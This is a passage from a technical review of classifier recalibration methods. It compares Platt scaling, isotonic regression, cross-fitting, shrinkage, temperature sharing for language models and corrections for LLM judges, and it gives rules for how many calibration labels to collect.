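Alasalmi and colleagues also report that a Gaussian process, a type of Bayesian classifier, had by far the lowest log loss on five of the six datasets. This is doubtful, because the other classifiers' log losses appear to be twice their true size. On the contraceptive data, for example, the SVM's log loss is 1.15, while a constant forecast would have a log loss of 0.68, even though the SVM has a clearly better squared error. The percentages in the table aren't affected, since they compare the SVM with itself.

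*Beyond ECE* (2026) found the same false certainty in isotonic regression. It fitted XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, to 15 real datasets and counted those on which confident predictions failed too often. There were 6 such datasets before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. The paper attributes the increase to the probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 that isotonic regression assigns at the two ends of the score range.

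### Generating calibration data by repeated cross-validation

The remedy that Alasalmi and colleagues propose uses the whole training set for recalibration instead of a tenth of it. It works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random, train the classifier on one part and score the cases in the other. Record each score with its label.
2. Repeat with new random splits until there are as many pairs of scores and labels as desired.
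3. Put pairs with similar scores into groups, and replace each group by its average score and its share of positives.
4. Fit the calibration map to the groups. Train the final classifier on the whole training set and apply the map to its scores.

The procedure creates more pairs but no new labels, so in the simulation a thousand pairs would still rest on the same 180 training labels. It helps because it uses 180 labels instead of 18 and averages over many random splits. The final classifier also keeps all its training cases. However, the map is fitted to scores from classifiers trained on fewer cases, and these scores may differ slightly from those of the final classifier.

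In the simulation, generated data undid all the damage. It also lowered the random forest's error from 0.052 to 0.039 and the neural network's from 0.047 to 0.039, about the level of the Gaussian process. Naive Bayes did not improve. Alasalmi and colleagues think it was too simple to capture how the features interact. If so, no function of its score could supply the missing information.

On the real data, the method improved naive Bayes on all six datasets and random forests on five, although one of those gains could have been due to chance. The SVM improved on one dataset and didn't change significantly on the others. The neural network improved on one dataset, but its log loss rose by 2% on another. The method therefore helped mainly where the original probabilities were poor. It also worked when Alasalmi and colleagues removed most of one class from the letters data, leaving between 3%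 and 12% of cases positive.

The third step, grouping, was essential for random forests. Without it, the generated data made them worse on three datasets and better on only one. On the mammography data, the log loss rose by 73% without grouping and fell by 40% with it. Ungrouped labels are all 0 or 1, and the same case can appear many times with the same label, so the map's probabilities at the ends easily get too close to 0 or 1. Grouping replaces these labels with shares of positives, which has a similar effect to Platt's smoothed targets.

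Random forests can use every label without extra training. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, so a given case can be scored by the trees that weren't trained on it. These out-of-bag scores worked well in the simulation, with an error of 0.041, but on the real data they improved the log loss on only one of the six datasets and made it significantly worse on four.

For naive Bayes, random forests and SVMs, generating the data added only a few seconds of computing time. It would take far longer for a large model, because every split requires retraining the classifier. Alasalmi and colleagues combined the generated data only with the near-isotonic map. A Platt curve fitted to the same data would have had less variance and might have done better still, but they didn't test one.

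### What the largest benchmark found

*CalArena*, the 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues, compares many more maps. Its binary part has three sets of experiments, each pairing a dataset with a trained model:

- 832 experiments with eight classical models, such as boosted trees and logistic regression, on 104 tabular datasets
- 314 experiments with 11 recent and highly rated tabular models on 30 datasets
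- 13 experiments with image classifiers on three datasets

The main measure is the win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats, averaged over experiments. Leaving the scores unchanged counts as one of the methods. It was competitive on the classical models but did badly on the image classifiers, where Platt scaling on logits ranked first. On the recent tabular models, its win rate was below 0.5, while those of spline calibration, quadratic scaling and beta calibration were all above 0.7.

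A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so Berta and colleagues also report average improvements. The table gives some of them, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean the map made the probabilities worse.

| Map | Brier score, classical tabular | Brier score, recent tabular | Brier score, images | Log loss, classical tabular | ECE, classical tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
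| Spline | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | −16.22 | 1.81 |
| Histogram, equal-width bins | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 | −10.41 | 2.13 |
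| Scaling-binning | −0.32 | −0.25 | 2.84 | 0.65 | 2.26 |
| Histogram, equal-mass bins | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | −12.52 | 2.44 |

The gains on tabular data are tiny. Quadratic scaling lowered the Brier score of the classical models by an average of 0.0036, with a 95% interval of ±0.0039. Most maps have a positive average gain, even though the unchanged scores were better in about half of their comparisons. This suggests that the gains come mostly from a minority of badly calibrated models, and that recalibration made little difference to many of the others or made them slightly worse.

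Nearly any reasonable map helps when the base model is badly calibrated. The image classifiers gained about ten times as much from recalibration as the tabular models, and the choice of map mattered less. Even the equal-mass histogram, the worst map in the tabular experiments, achieved three quarters of the largest gain.

The equal-mass histogram improved ECE the most on the classical models (last column) but had the worst Brier score, which shows why Berta and colleagues don't rank maps by ECE.

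Equal-width bins did better than equal-mass bins on tabular data, although equal-mass bins are less noisy. This is likely because many of these datasets have few high scores, which equal-mass bins combine into one wide bin. On images, equal-mass bins did better, probably because overconfident classifiers put most scores close to 0 or 1, where equal-width bins can't separate them.

An extreme case comes from Berta and colleagues' eight experiments on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They fitted a separate binary map for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With ten equal-mass bins, this lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. About one image in 1,000 belongs to a given class, and the top bin for that class holds a tenth of all images. Even if the bin contains every image of the class, they make up only 1% of the bin. Each image lands in the top bin of many classes, which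 all receive about the same probability, so the probabilities no longer identify the most likely class. Isotonic regression, which can make a narrow block for the highest scores, lowered accuracy by only one point.

These results don't rule out binning in general. Both histogram methods had a target of ten bins regardless of the size of the calibration set, although in theory the number of bins should grow with the number of labels. Berta and colleagues list the size of every calibration set in their data files but report only averages over all sizes. Unlike the credit-default experiment with histogram binning and scaling-binning, these averages can't show the calibration set size at which one method overtakes another.

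Flexible maps can do well if something keeps them from fitting noise, such as the spline's penalty on sharp bends. Berta and colleagues also tried CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, as a calibration map. It did poorly on the classical tabular models with default settings. Its results improved when they either limited the size of its trees or made the probability rise with the score, and were best when they did both.

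### Venn–Abers and strong base models

Another benchmark seems to contradict *CalArena* on Venn–Abers prediction. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers on binary tabular datasets with five maps: Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression, Venn–Abers prediction and the less common Pearsonify. Venn–Abers prediction lowered the log loss most, by 14.2% on average, followed by beta calibration (13.7%) and Platt scaling (9.8%). Isotonic regression raised it slightly and Pearsonify raised it a lot. In *CalArena*, Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on the unchanged scores of tabular models.

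Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Venn–Abers prediction never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so log loss favours it. In *CalArena*'s experiments with classical models, it ranks fourth of 20 by average log loss but ninth by Brier score. The methods are also much closer in Manokhin and Grønhaug's Brier results, where the average improvement is 4.1% for Venn–Abers prediction, 3.9% for beta calibration and 3.7% for isotonic regression.

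Average improvement and win rate can also rank methods differently. Beta calibration improved the log loss in 67% of Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparisons and Venn–Abers prediction in 63%, but Venn–Abers prediction had slightly more very large improvements and fewer very large failures. Venn–Abers prediction therefore has the better average, but a count of wins would put beta calibration first, as *CalArena* does. The rankings also differ for *CalArena*'s image classifiers, where Venn–Abers prediction has the largest average gain in Brier score but only the fourth-best win rate.

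The base models and the competing maps also differed. Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak classifiers such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours can give the true class a probability of 0, and a map that removes such errors greatly improves log loss. The recent tabular models in *CalArena* were all highly rated, so they probably made fewer such errors. Two of *CalArena*'s best maps, quadratic scaling and the spline, were not among Manokhin and Grønhaug's five.

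Platt scaling improved the log loss in only half of Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparisons. They may have fitted it to raw probabilities, as scikit-learn does, which would help explain the result. With the recent tabular models in *CalArena*, Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 0.014 when fitted to logits, but by only 0.007 when fitted to raw probabilities.

The two studies ranked beta calibration similarly, second in one and third in the other. In both, isotonic regression did much better by Brier score than by log loss.

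Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration seldom helped the strongest classifiers. CatBoost, the explainable boosting machine and the pretrained network TabICL all ranked higher by log loss without recalibration than with any of the five maps. The exception was TabPFN v2, another pretrained network, which ranked higher with beta calibration. In *CalArena*, the best maps improved strong tabular models fairly consistently, but the gains were small.

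The difference may lie in what each study compared. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so their recalibrated models had learned from fewer cases than the unchanged ones. They note that they can't separate the effect of the map from that of the smaller training set. Berta and colleagues applied every map to the same trained model, so their results don't measure any harm from training on fewer cases.

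The relevant comparison depends on where the labels come from. A team that must split one dataset between training and calibration faces the choice that Manokhin and Grønhaug tested. If its classifier is strong, it may do better to train on all the data and not recalibrate the scores. A hospital that has bought a finished model and collected 500 labels of its own can't use them to train that model, so the comparison in *CalArena* is more relevant.

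## Making scarce labels go further

Cross-fitting lets a team with one small dataset use every label for both training and calibration. A hospital with a finished model can't use cross-fitting, but it can limit how much a few labels change the model's scores, or draw on labels from related tasks.

### Cross-fitting

With 1,000 labelled cases, cross-fitting works as follows:

1. Divide the cases at random into five groups (folds) of 200, each with the same share of positives.
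2. Train five models, leaving out a different fold each time.
3. Score each case with the model that did not see it in training.
4. Fit one calibration map to all 1,000 scores and their labels.
5. Train a final model on all 1,000 cases and apply the map to its scores.

Holding out a single fold would leave 200 labels for the map and 800 for the model. Pooling all five folds lowers the upper bound on Platt scaling's variance from 0.0025 to about 0.0005, and the final model trains on all the data. This takes six training runs instead of one.

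The main weakness is that the map is fitted to models trained on 800 cases but applied to a final model trained on all 1,000. The final model will usually be slightly more accurate and often less overconfident, so the map tends to correct too much. The mismatch is small if the extra 200 cases hardly improve the model. Using more folds also reduces it, since with ten folds each model trains on 900 cases.

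Using one fold per case would nearly remove the mismatch, but it can ruin the map. Suppose the features are useless and each model can only return the share of positives among its training cases. With 10 positives in 100 cases, a model trained without one of the positives returns 9/99, or 9.1%, and a model trained without one of the negatives returns 10/99, or 10.1%. Every positive case then scores lower than every negative one, so a curve fitted to these scores would separate the two classes perfectly, using a rule that fails on new cases. Folds with equal shares of positives prevent this.

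Cross-fitting also assumes that the folds are independent. If one patient has records in two folds, a model may be trained on one record and then score the other. That score resembles a training score, so the map corrects too little. Keeping all of a patient's records in one fold avoids the problem.

scikit-learn offers an alternative without the mismatch, which was the default in version 1.0. It fits a separate map to each of the five models, using the fold that the model left out, and averages the five corrected probabilities for each new case. The average of several models is often a little more accurate than a single model, but predictions take about five times as long.

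Each separate map is fitted to only a fifth of the labels. If 5 of 100 cases are positive, each fold contains one positive, which is far too few to fit a curve, whereas a pooled map uses all five. With larger folds, averaging the maps cancels much of the noise because each map uses different labels. Averaging also reduces the false certainty of isotonic regression, since the average is 0 only where all five maps give 0.

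In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta and colleagues fitted every calibration map to pooled scores from eight folds. They had already used the same labels to choose each model's settings and, for most kinds of model, to decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that reusing the labels risks overfitting, but many of the maps still improved average scores on separate test cases.

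### Out-of-bag scores

A random forest provides held-out scores without extra training, because the trees that did not train on a case can score it. Each tree draws its n training cases with replacement, so it leaves out a given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The user fits the calibration map to these out-of-bag scores and applies it to the scores of the whole forest.

Each out-of-bag score averages fewer trees than a score from the full forest. In a forest of 500, about 184 trees contribute to each out-of-bag score. If each tree has an even chance of voting yes, the share of yes votes has a standard error of 0.037 with 184 trees and 0.022 with 500. In a forest of 25 trees, the standard error is 0.16 for out-of-bag scores and 0.10 for the full forest. Noisier scores make the fitted curve too flat for the full forest, so the method needs a large forest. In experiments by Alasalmi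 and colleagues, it did harm on four of six real datasets.

### Shrinking the correction

Shrinkage moves an uncertain estimate toward a value that seemed plausible before the labels were collected. It needs no retraining, so it also works for a model that is already trained.

A histogram bin with no positives among its 10 cases would normally predict 0. Suppose the base model's scores in that bin average 0.15, and the user trusts that figure as much as 10 labelled cases. The estimate becomes

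(0 + 10 × 0.15) / (10 + 10) = 0.075.

In general, with k positives among m cases and a prior estimate π worth w cases, the estimate is (k + wπ)/(m + w). Platt's smoothed targets use a similar formula. The prior matters less as m grows, and a bin of 1,000 cases with no positives would predict 0.0015.

In the bin of 10, shrinkage halves the standard error, but the estimate keeps half of any error in the prior. The expected squared error falls if the true rate is between about 4% and 42%, and rises otherwise. Using the base model's average score in each bin as the prior pulls the calibration map toward the identity, while using the overall event rate pulls it toward a constant forecast.

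For a logistic map σ(az + b) on logits, the equivalent is to minimise

total log loss + λ[(a − 1)² + b²].

The penalty is zero when a = 1 and b = 0, the values that leave every score unchanged. The total log loss grows with the number of labels, n, so a fixed λ has less influence as n increases. Minimising the average log loss instead has the same effect if λ is divided by n.

How much the penalty shrinks the fitted intercept depends on the Fisher information, I. If the slope is known to be 1, the penalty multiplies the intercept by about I/(I + 2λ). For an event with a 5% rate and λ = 1, this factor is 0.70 with 100 labels and 0.96 with 1,000. With 100 labels, the penalty halves the intercept's expected squared error if the scores were already calibrated. If they weren't, it still reduces that error unless the true odds are more than about three times the predicted odds or less than about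 a third of them.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies such a penalty to beta calibration, σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c). It is

λ[½(|a − 1| + |b − 1| + |c|) + ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + c²)],

with λ fixed at 0.01. The absolute values can hold a parameter exactly at its starting value when the labels give little reason to move it. Li defines log loss as an average over cases. If the fitting uses that average, this penalty keeps its full influence however many labels there are.

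Another method is to fit the map freely and then mix its output with the original score. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* gives the fitted map a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of calibration cases above the threshold. The weight is 9% with 5 cases, 50% with 50 and 80% with 200. This is the same as the bin formula with a prior worth 50 cases. The value of 50 was chosen in advance, so it may not be the best one.

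The simulations measured the average distance between the calibration curve above the threshold and the diagonal. When the original forecasts were already calibrated and there were about 5 relevant cases, the full correction increased this distance by 0.261 and the shrunken one increased it by 0.0075. When the forecasts were moderately wrong, the full correction increased the distance by 0.023, while the shrunken one reduced it by 0.056. When they were badly wrong, both versions helped even with 5 cases. The largest improvement came from the full correction with about 200 cases. These were forecasts of continuous quantities, so the numbers don't apply directly to classifiers.

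Shrinkage toward the identity assumes the base model is roughly right. Llama-3.1-8B was so overconfident on the hard word problems in Ma and colleagues' experiment that a weight of one half would leave a gap of about 0.31, far larger than the gap from a constant forecast fitted to the same 50 labels.

### Structured matrix scaling

Penalties matter most when the number of classes, K, is large, because that is when matrix scaling overfits most. Structured matrix scaling, the method that Berta and colleagues propose, penalises some of these parameters much more than others:

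1. Fit temperature scaling, so that the penalties have a similar effect on confident and cautious models.
2. Starting from the identity, allow each class its own slope and intercept, and allow each class's score to affect every other class.
3. Minimise the average log loss plus K/n times the sum of squared changes to the slopes, K/n times the sum of squared intercepts, and K(K − 1)/n times the sum of squared cross-class effects.

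With 10 classes and 1,000 labels, the two penalty weights are 0.01 and 0.09. With 100 classes and as many labels, they are 0.1 and 9.9, so the map stays close to temperature scaling unless the labels provide strong evidence for a change. Having ten times as many labels would divide both weights by ten.

Berta and colleagues tried to improve on these simple weights by tuning them on 33 datasets. The tuned weights did about as well as the simple ones on 32 other datasets, so the researchers kept the simple ones as the default. Users therefore don't need to set aside labels for tuning.

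The table gives the average change over 1,365 experiments with classifiers for tabular data, covering 65 datasets with more than two classes. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Map | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling, structured penalty | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
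| Matrix scaling, older penalty (Dirichlet calibration) | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalty | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Berta and colleagues found that matrix scaling without a penalty made the log loss worse on almost half the datasets. With the structured penalty, it had the best average rank in every group, whether they grouped the datasets by number of labels or classes. The comparison with Dirichlet calibration is less certain, because they used its default penalty instead of tuning the penalty for each dataset as the method's inventors recommend.

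The gain over temperature scaling can be small. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the method lowered log loss by an extra 0.006 to 0.027 for four networks and 0.139 for the fifth, LeNet-5. It also assumes that most cross-class effects are close to zero. If a model regularly confuses two of its 100 classes, a small calibration set won't be enough to correct the confusion.

### Sharing a temperature across tasks

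People often use a language model on a new task for which they have no labels at all, although labels exist for many similar tasks. Thermometer, the method of Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, uses those labels to predict the new task's temperature:

1. Collect labelled questions from many tasks, along with the language model's internal representation of each question.
2. Train a small network to turn each representation into a temperature. Average the temperatures within each task, and adjust the network to lower the log loss on the labelled answers. A weak prior favours a temperature of 1.
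3. For a new task, run the network on unlabelled questions and use the average temperature.

Shen and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, now an old model, on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. They predicted each subject's temperature from the other 56.

| Method | Labels from the subject itself | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One temperature fitted to the other 56 subjects | None | 0.119 | 1.253 |
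| Thermometer | None | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Temperature scaling | All | 0.062 | 1.205 |

The single shared temperature achieved 91% of the improvement in log loss that was possible with the subject's own labels, and Thermometer achieved 97%, so most of the benefit came from sharing. Thermometer also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling fitted to fewer than about 30 labels from the subject.

These results depend on how similar the tasks are. On 23 more varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Thermometer did no better than the single shared temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, within the margin of error, but it worked for larger models in the same family. Its accuracy improved sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten.

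Sharing across different models is riskier. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Across 14 model-task pairs, it reports an average ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature for all pairs, 0.155 with one per task and 0.072 with one per pair. The models evidently differed too much to share a correction. These figures don't show whether one correction would work across a single model's tasks, as Thermometer assumes.

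Temperature scaling also can't lower a stated confidence of 90% below 50%, so it can't correct a model that is right less than half the time. For the smallest model in the same paper, the search for the best temperature reached the limit of the allowed range.

More flexible corrections also transfer only partly. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of questions lowered the ECE on other sets by about 14 percentage points on average, a smaller gain than from training on the same set. Transfer was fairly stable between the question sets TriviaQA and SciQ, and weaker to or from PopQA.

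### Using the examples in a prompt

A prompt for a classification task often includes a few labelled examples. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses these examples as a tiny calibration set. Its method, Calibformer, has the language model predict each example's label from the examples before it. A small network then compares these predictions with the true labels and estimates the probability that the model's answer to the new question is right.

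Dhar and colleagues trained this network once, on three language models and ten tasks, then applied it without retraining to four other models and eight other tasks. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each label, while Thermometer needs access to the model's internals. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, for prompts with randomly chosen examples, using a smoothed version of ECE that avoids bins.

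| Language model | No recalibration | Temperature fitted to the prompt's examples | Calibformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The map's flexibility mattered more than the network's design. On the three smaller models, with 5 to 15 examples per prompt, the average ECE was 18.1 without recalibration, 11.1 with isotonic regression and 8.6 with beta calibration. Calibformer reached 5.4, but a plain logistic regression on a summary of the model's predictions reached 5.7. The main advantage therefore seems to come from learning on other tasks, with a smaller adjustment from the prompt's own labels.

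Calibformer can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On one task that Qwen handled well, choosing examples similar to the question gave an ECE of 4.3. Calibformer raised this to 6.3, and temperature scaling raised it to 7.3. Dhar and colleagues included artificially well-calibrated cases in the training data to reduce this harm. Their method has no theoretical guarantee, and it assumes that a new model makes the same kinds of errors as those in the network's training data.

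### Correcting automated graders

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another, because human grades are expensive. A small set of human grades can correct the automated grader. How many are needed depends on whether the user wants a correct average grade or a correct probability for each answer.

To estimate the overall share of good answers from a judge's verdicts, it is enough to estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If it passes 70% of all answers, the true share of good ones, θ, satisfies 0.9θ + 0.4(1 − θ) = 0.7, so θ is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction can be more precise than using the human grades alone, depending on the judge's two rates and on θ. It works badly when the judge passes good and bad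 answers at nearly the same rate, because small errors in the estimated rates then have a large effect on the result. The correction also doesn't identify which answers are good.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares ways of adjusting a judge's numerical scores using 8, 32 or 128 conversations with human scores. It recommends shifting and stretching the judge's scores to give them the same mean and standard deviation as the human ones. This method has only two parameters, but an adjusted score can differ from the average human score of the conversations that receive it. For example, suppose the judge and human scores are linearly related with a correlation of 0.5. Conversations that the judge puts two standard deviations above the mean will average only one above it by human scores, but their adjusted scores will still be two above it.

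Fitting a map to the labels avoids that error. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted statistical models to 20 to 320 human labels. Both its own method and ordinary logistic regression consistently beat the LLM's raw judgments on log loss, calibration error and accuracy.

Isotonic regression can work with a few hundred labels when the aim is to compare systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts. With labels for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, the corrected scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Confidence intervals from the raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the fitted map did so about 95% of the time. That uncertainty made up roughly 90% of the total variance, so more labels would have helped far more than more judged prompts. The labels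 came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge's scores can be corrected to match an expensive judge's labels, which may be easier than matching human labels.

A map fitted to one chatbot's answers can fail on another's, for example if the second writes longer answers and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Landesberg and Narayan therefore label a small sample from each new chatbot and check whether the label minus the corrected score averages zero. Three of the new chatbots passed, but one they had designed to be unhelpful failed, with an average of −0.31. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, 50 labels give a standard error of 0.04, which is easily small enough to detect a failure of that size. The check can miss errors at high and low scores that cancel each other out.

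One way to combine votes from several judges is a table with a separate probability for every pattern of votes. Such a table could capture any interaction between judges, but five yes-or-no judges produce 32 patterns, so 100 labels would give about three per pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that simpler combinations often captured most of the useful information on real benchmarks. Full tables were worthwhile only when interactions were strong and there were enough labels to fill the cells.

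Li combines the judges' votes using a simple formula with built-in shrinkage. A judge that was right on c of n labelled comparisons gets a weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). Three right answers out of three give a weight of 1.39 instead of infinity, and a judge with no labels gets zero. A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its votes count as evidence for the opposite answer. The formula treats the judges' errors as independent, which makes the combined probability overconfident when they share mistakes. Li therefore recalibrates the result with a Platt curve and then with the penalised beta calibration.

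On four benchmarks, with 175 to about 1,490 calibration labels, keeping every judge gave a lower log loss than keeping only the five most accurate. With 175 labels and 38 judges, the loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five. A log loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the right verdict a probability of about 98%. That is surprisingly high for a panel with many weak judges, so the exact figures need some caution.

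## How many labels to collect and which method to use

Most published sample-size rules are for either fitting a calibration map or checking a model's calibration on new cases. Some come from formulas and others from experiments. The best known began as an experimental result and has lasted partly because people have repeated it.

### Published rules and their basis

scikit-learn's documentation for *CalibratedClassifierCV*, its recalibration tool, advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases because it tends to overfit. The user guide states that isotonic regression performs at least as well as Platt scaling above about 1,000 cases, citing a 2005 experiment by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana on eight problems. Version 1.0 of the guide has the same sentence and source, so the rule now persists partly out of habit.

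The figure may also be too low for current users, because the 2005 experiment fitted the sigmoid to raw probabilities. Scikit-learn's current documentation describes a stronger version that first converts the probabilities to logits. But Berta and colleagues described the library as using raw probabilities, so users should check which version they have installed.

Based on earlier experiments, Alasalmi and colleagues give a minimum of 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases, depending on the learning algorithm. They point out that holding out a tenth of the training data would then require at least 10,000 cases in total. The minimum suits nonparametric maps better than Platt scaling, which can start to help at about 200 labels if the scores are off by 0.05.

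Clinical researchers have separate rules for checking a risk model on new patients. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate a calibration intercept and slope, and 200 of each to draw a flexible calibration curve. They based these numbers on earlier studies and their own simulations, which tested a correct model on samples of 100 to 1,000 patients. The flexible curves varied more from sample to sample than the slope did. They chose 200 as a convenient round number, and it isn't a threshold because the acceptable amount of variation is a matter of judgement.

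Simulations by Snell (2021) showed that 100 events may be too few for a precise estimate, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the fixed numbers with formulas. The user chooses how wide a confidence interval to accept, and the formulas give the number of cases needed.

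*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) applies sample-size formulas to a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients. Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 requires 2,137 patients. The formulas are derived mathematically, but the choice of interval width is subjective.

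These calculations are for checking a model, and Riley and colleagues say they don't cover updating one. But the regression that estimates the calibration intercept and slope is the same one that fits Platt scaling on logits, so the formulas also show how precisely a calibration set determines a Platt curve. The required precision differs, because a calibration map only has to be better than the unchanged scores.

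### Why the rarer class matters most

The simplest correction adds one number to every logit. If the scores don't vary much, the variance of that number is about

1/(number of events) + 1/(number of non-events).

The standard error of the log odds depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, so when errors are rare, adding correct outputs barely reduces it. With 40 errors among 300 model outputs, the standard error is 0.170. Another 40 errors would lower it to 0.128, but another 2,700 correct outputs would lower it only to 0.159.

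Riley and colleagues derive a similar formula for the ratio of observed to expected events, O/E. The standard error of log(O/E) is about √((1 − φ)/O), where φ is the event rate and O is the number of observed events. For a model that is right on average, an interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires 385 cases at an event rate of 50% and 3,461 at a rate of 10%. The lower rate requires nine times as many cases, but the number of events only rises from 193 to 346.

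The number of examples in the rarer class is a less complete guide to how precisely the slope can be estimated. Getting an interval 0.2 wide for the slope takes 918 events for the covid-19 model but 529 for a deep vein thrombosis model, because the thrombosis model's scores are more spread out on the logit scale, which makes the slope easier to estimate.

When events are rare, labelling more of the high-scoring cases is a valid way to find them. The event rate at each score stays the same, so the true calibration curve doesn't change. However, the extra labels provide little information about low scores, and a curve of the wrong shape will fit the high scores at the expense of the low ones. Choosing cases by their outcome is a mistake unless the fit corrects for it. For example, adding errors that users have reported makes the model look worse at every score.

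### Choosing a map by the count of the rarer class

The next table gives the most flexible correction worth trying for each count. Leaving the scores unchanged is also an option in every row, and often the best one for a strong model. The third column shows, at 95% confidence, how far off the corrected odds could be in either direction when only the intercept is fitted and the other class is much larger.

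| Cases in the rarer class | Most flexible correction worth trying | Margin on the odds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | None | Factor of 1.9 or more | Derivation |
| 10 to 30 | Intercept only | 1.9 to 1.4 | Derivation |
| 30 to 200 | One or two parameters | 1.4 to 1.15 | Derivation and a few experiments |
| 200 to 500 | Three parameters or a penalised spline | 1.15 to 1.09 | Thin |
| Over 500 | Isotonic regression or bins | Under 1.09 | Thin, and mostly old |

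The boundaries are judgement calls. With 10 cases in the rarer class, the intercept has a standard error of about 0.32, so correcting it helps on average only if the true odds differ from the predicted odds by more than about 37%. A model can be that wrong, and then even a few labels are enough to justify a cautious correction.

With 30 cases, the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.2 if the logits have a standard deviation of about 1. That is precise enough to correct severe overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. In Ebrahim's simulation, 500 patients with about 50 events were enough for Platt scaling to improve a poor model, but it made good ones slightly worse. If there are only enough labels to fit one parameter and the event is rare, an intercept is usually better than a temperature. For badly calibrated models on very imbalanced data, scikit-learn likewise suggests Platt scaling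 over temperature scaling because it fits an intercept.

The boundary at 200 comes from the clinical rule for flexible calibration curves, although plotting a curve to check calibration is a different task from using one to recalibrate. *CalArena* found that a third parameter helped with larger calibration sets, but it didn't sort its results by the count of the rarer class. The boundary at 500 comes from the rule of 1,000 labels, which would contain 500 of each class if the classes were balanced. No experiment has tested this boundary for rare events. The bounds from Gupta and Ramdas are a better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee for every bin.

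### Closed testing

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal way to choose the simplest adequate correction. In its setting, a hospital wants to use an existing logistic regression with p coefficients on new patients. The hospital can keep the model, change the intercept, change the intercept and slope, or refit every coefficient.

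Each step uses a likelihood ratio test. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between two models, and the reference is a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra fitted number. The steps are:

1. Test the full refit against the original model, with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Test the full refit against the model with a new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
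3. Test the full refit against the model with a new intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise, adopt the full refit.

Testing every candidate against the original model would create several chances to reject the original by mistake. Testing in a fixed order limits this risk. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure changed it in 5% to 8% of samples, with the highest rates in the smallest samples.

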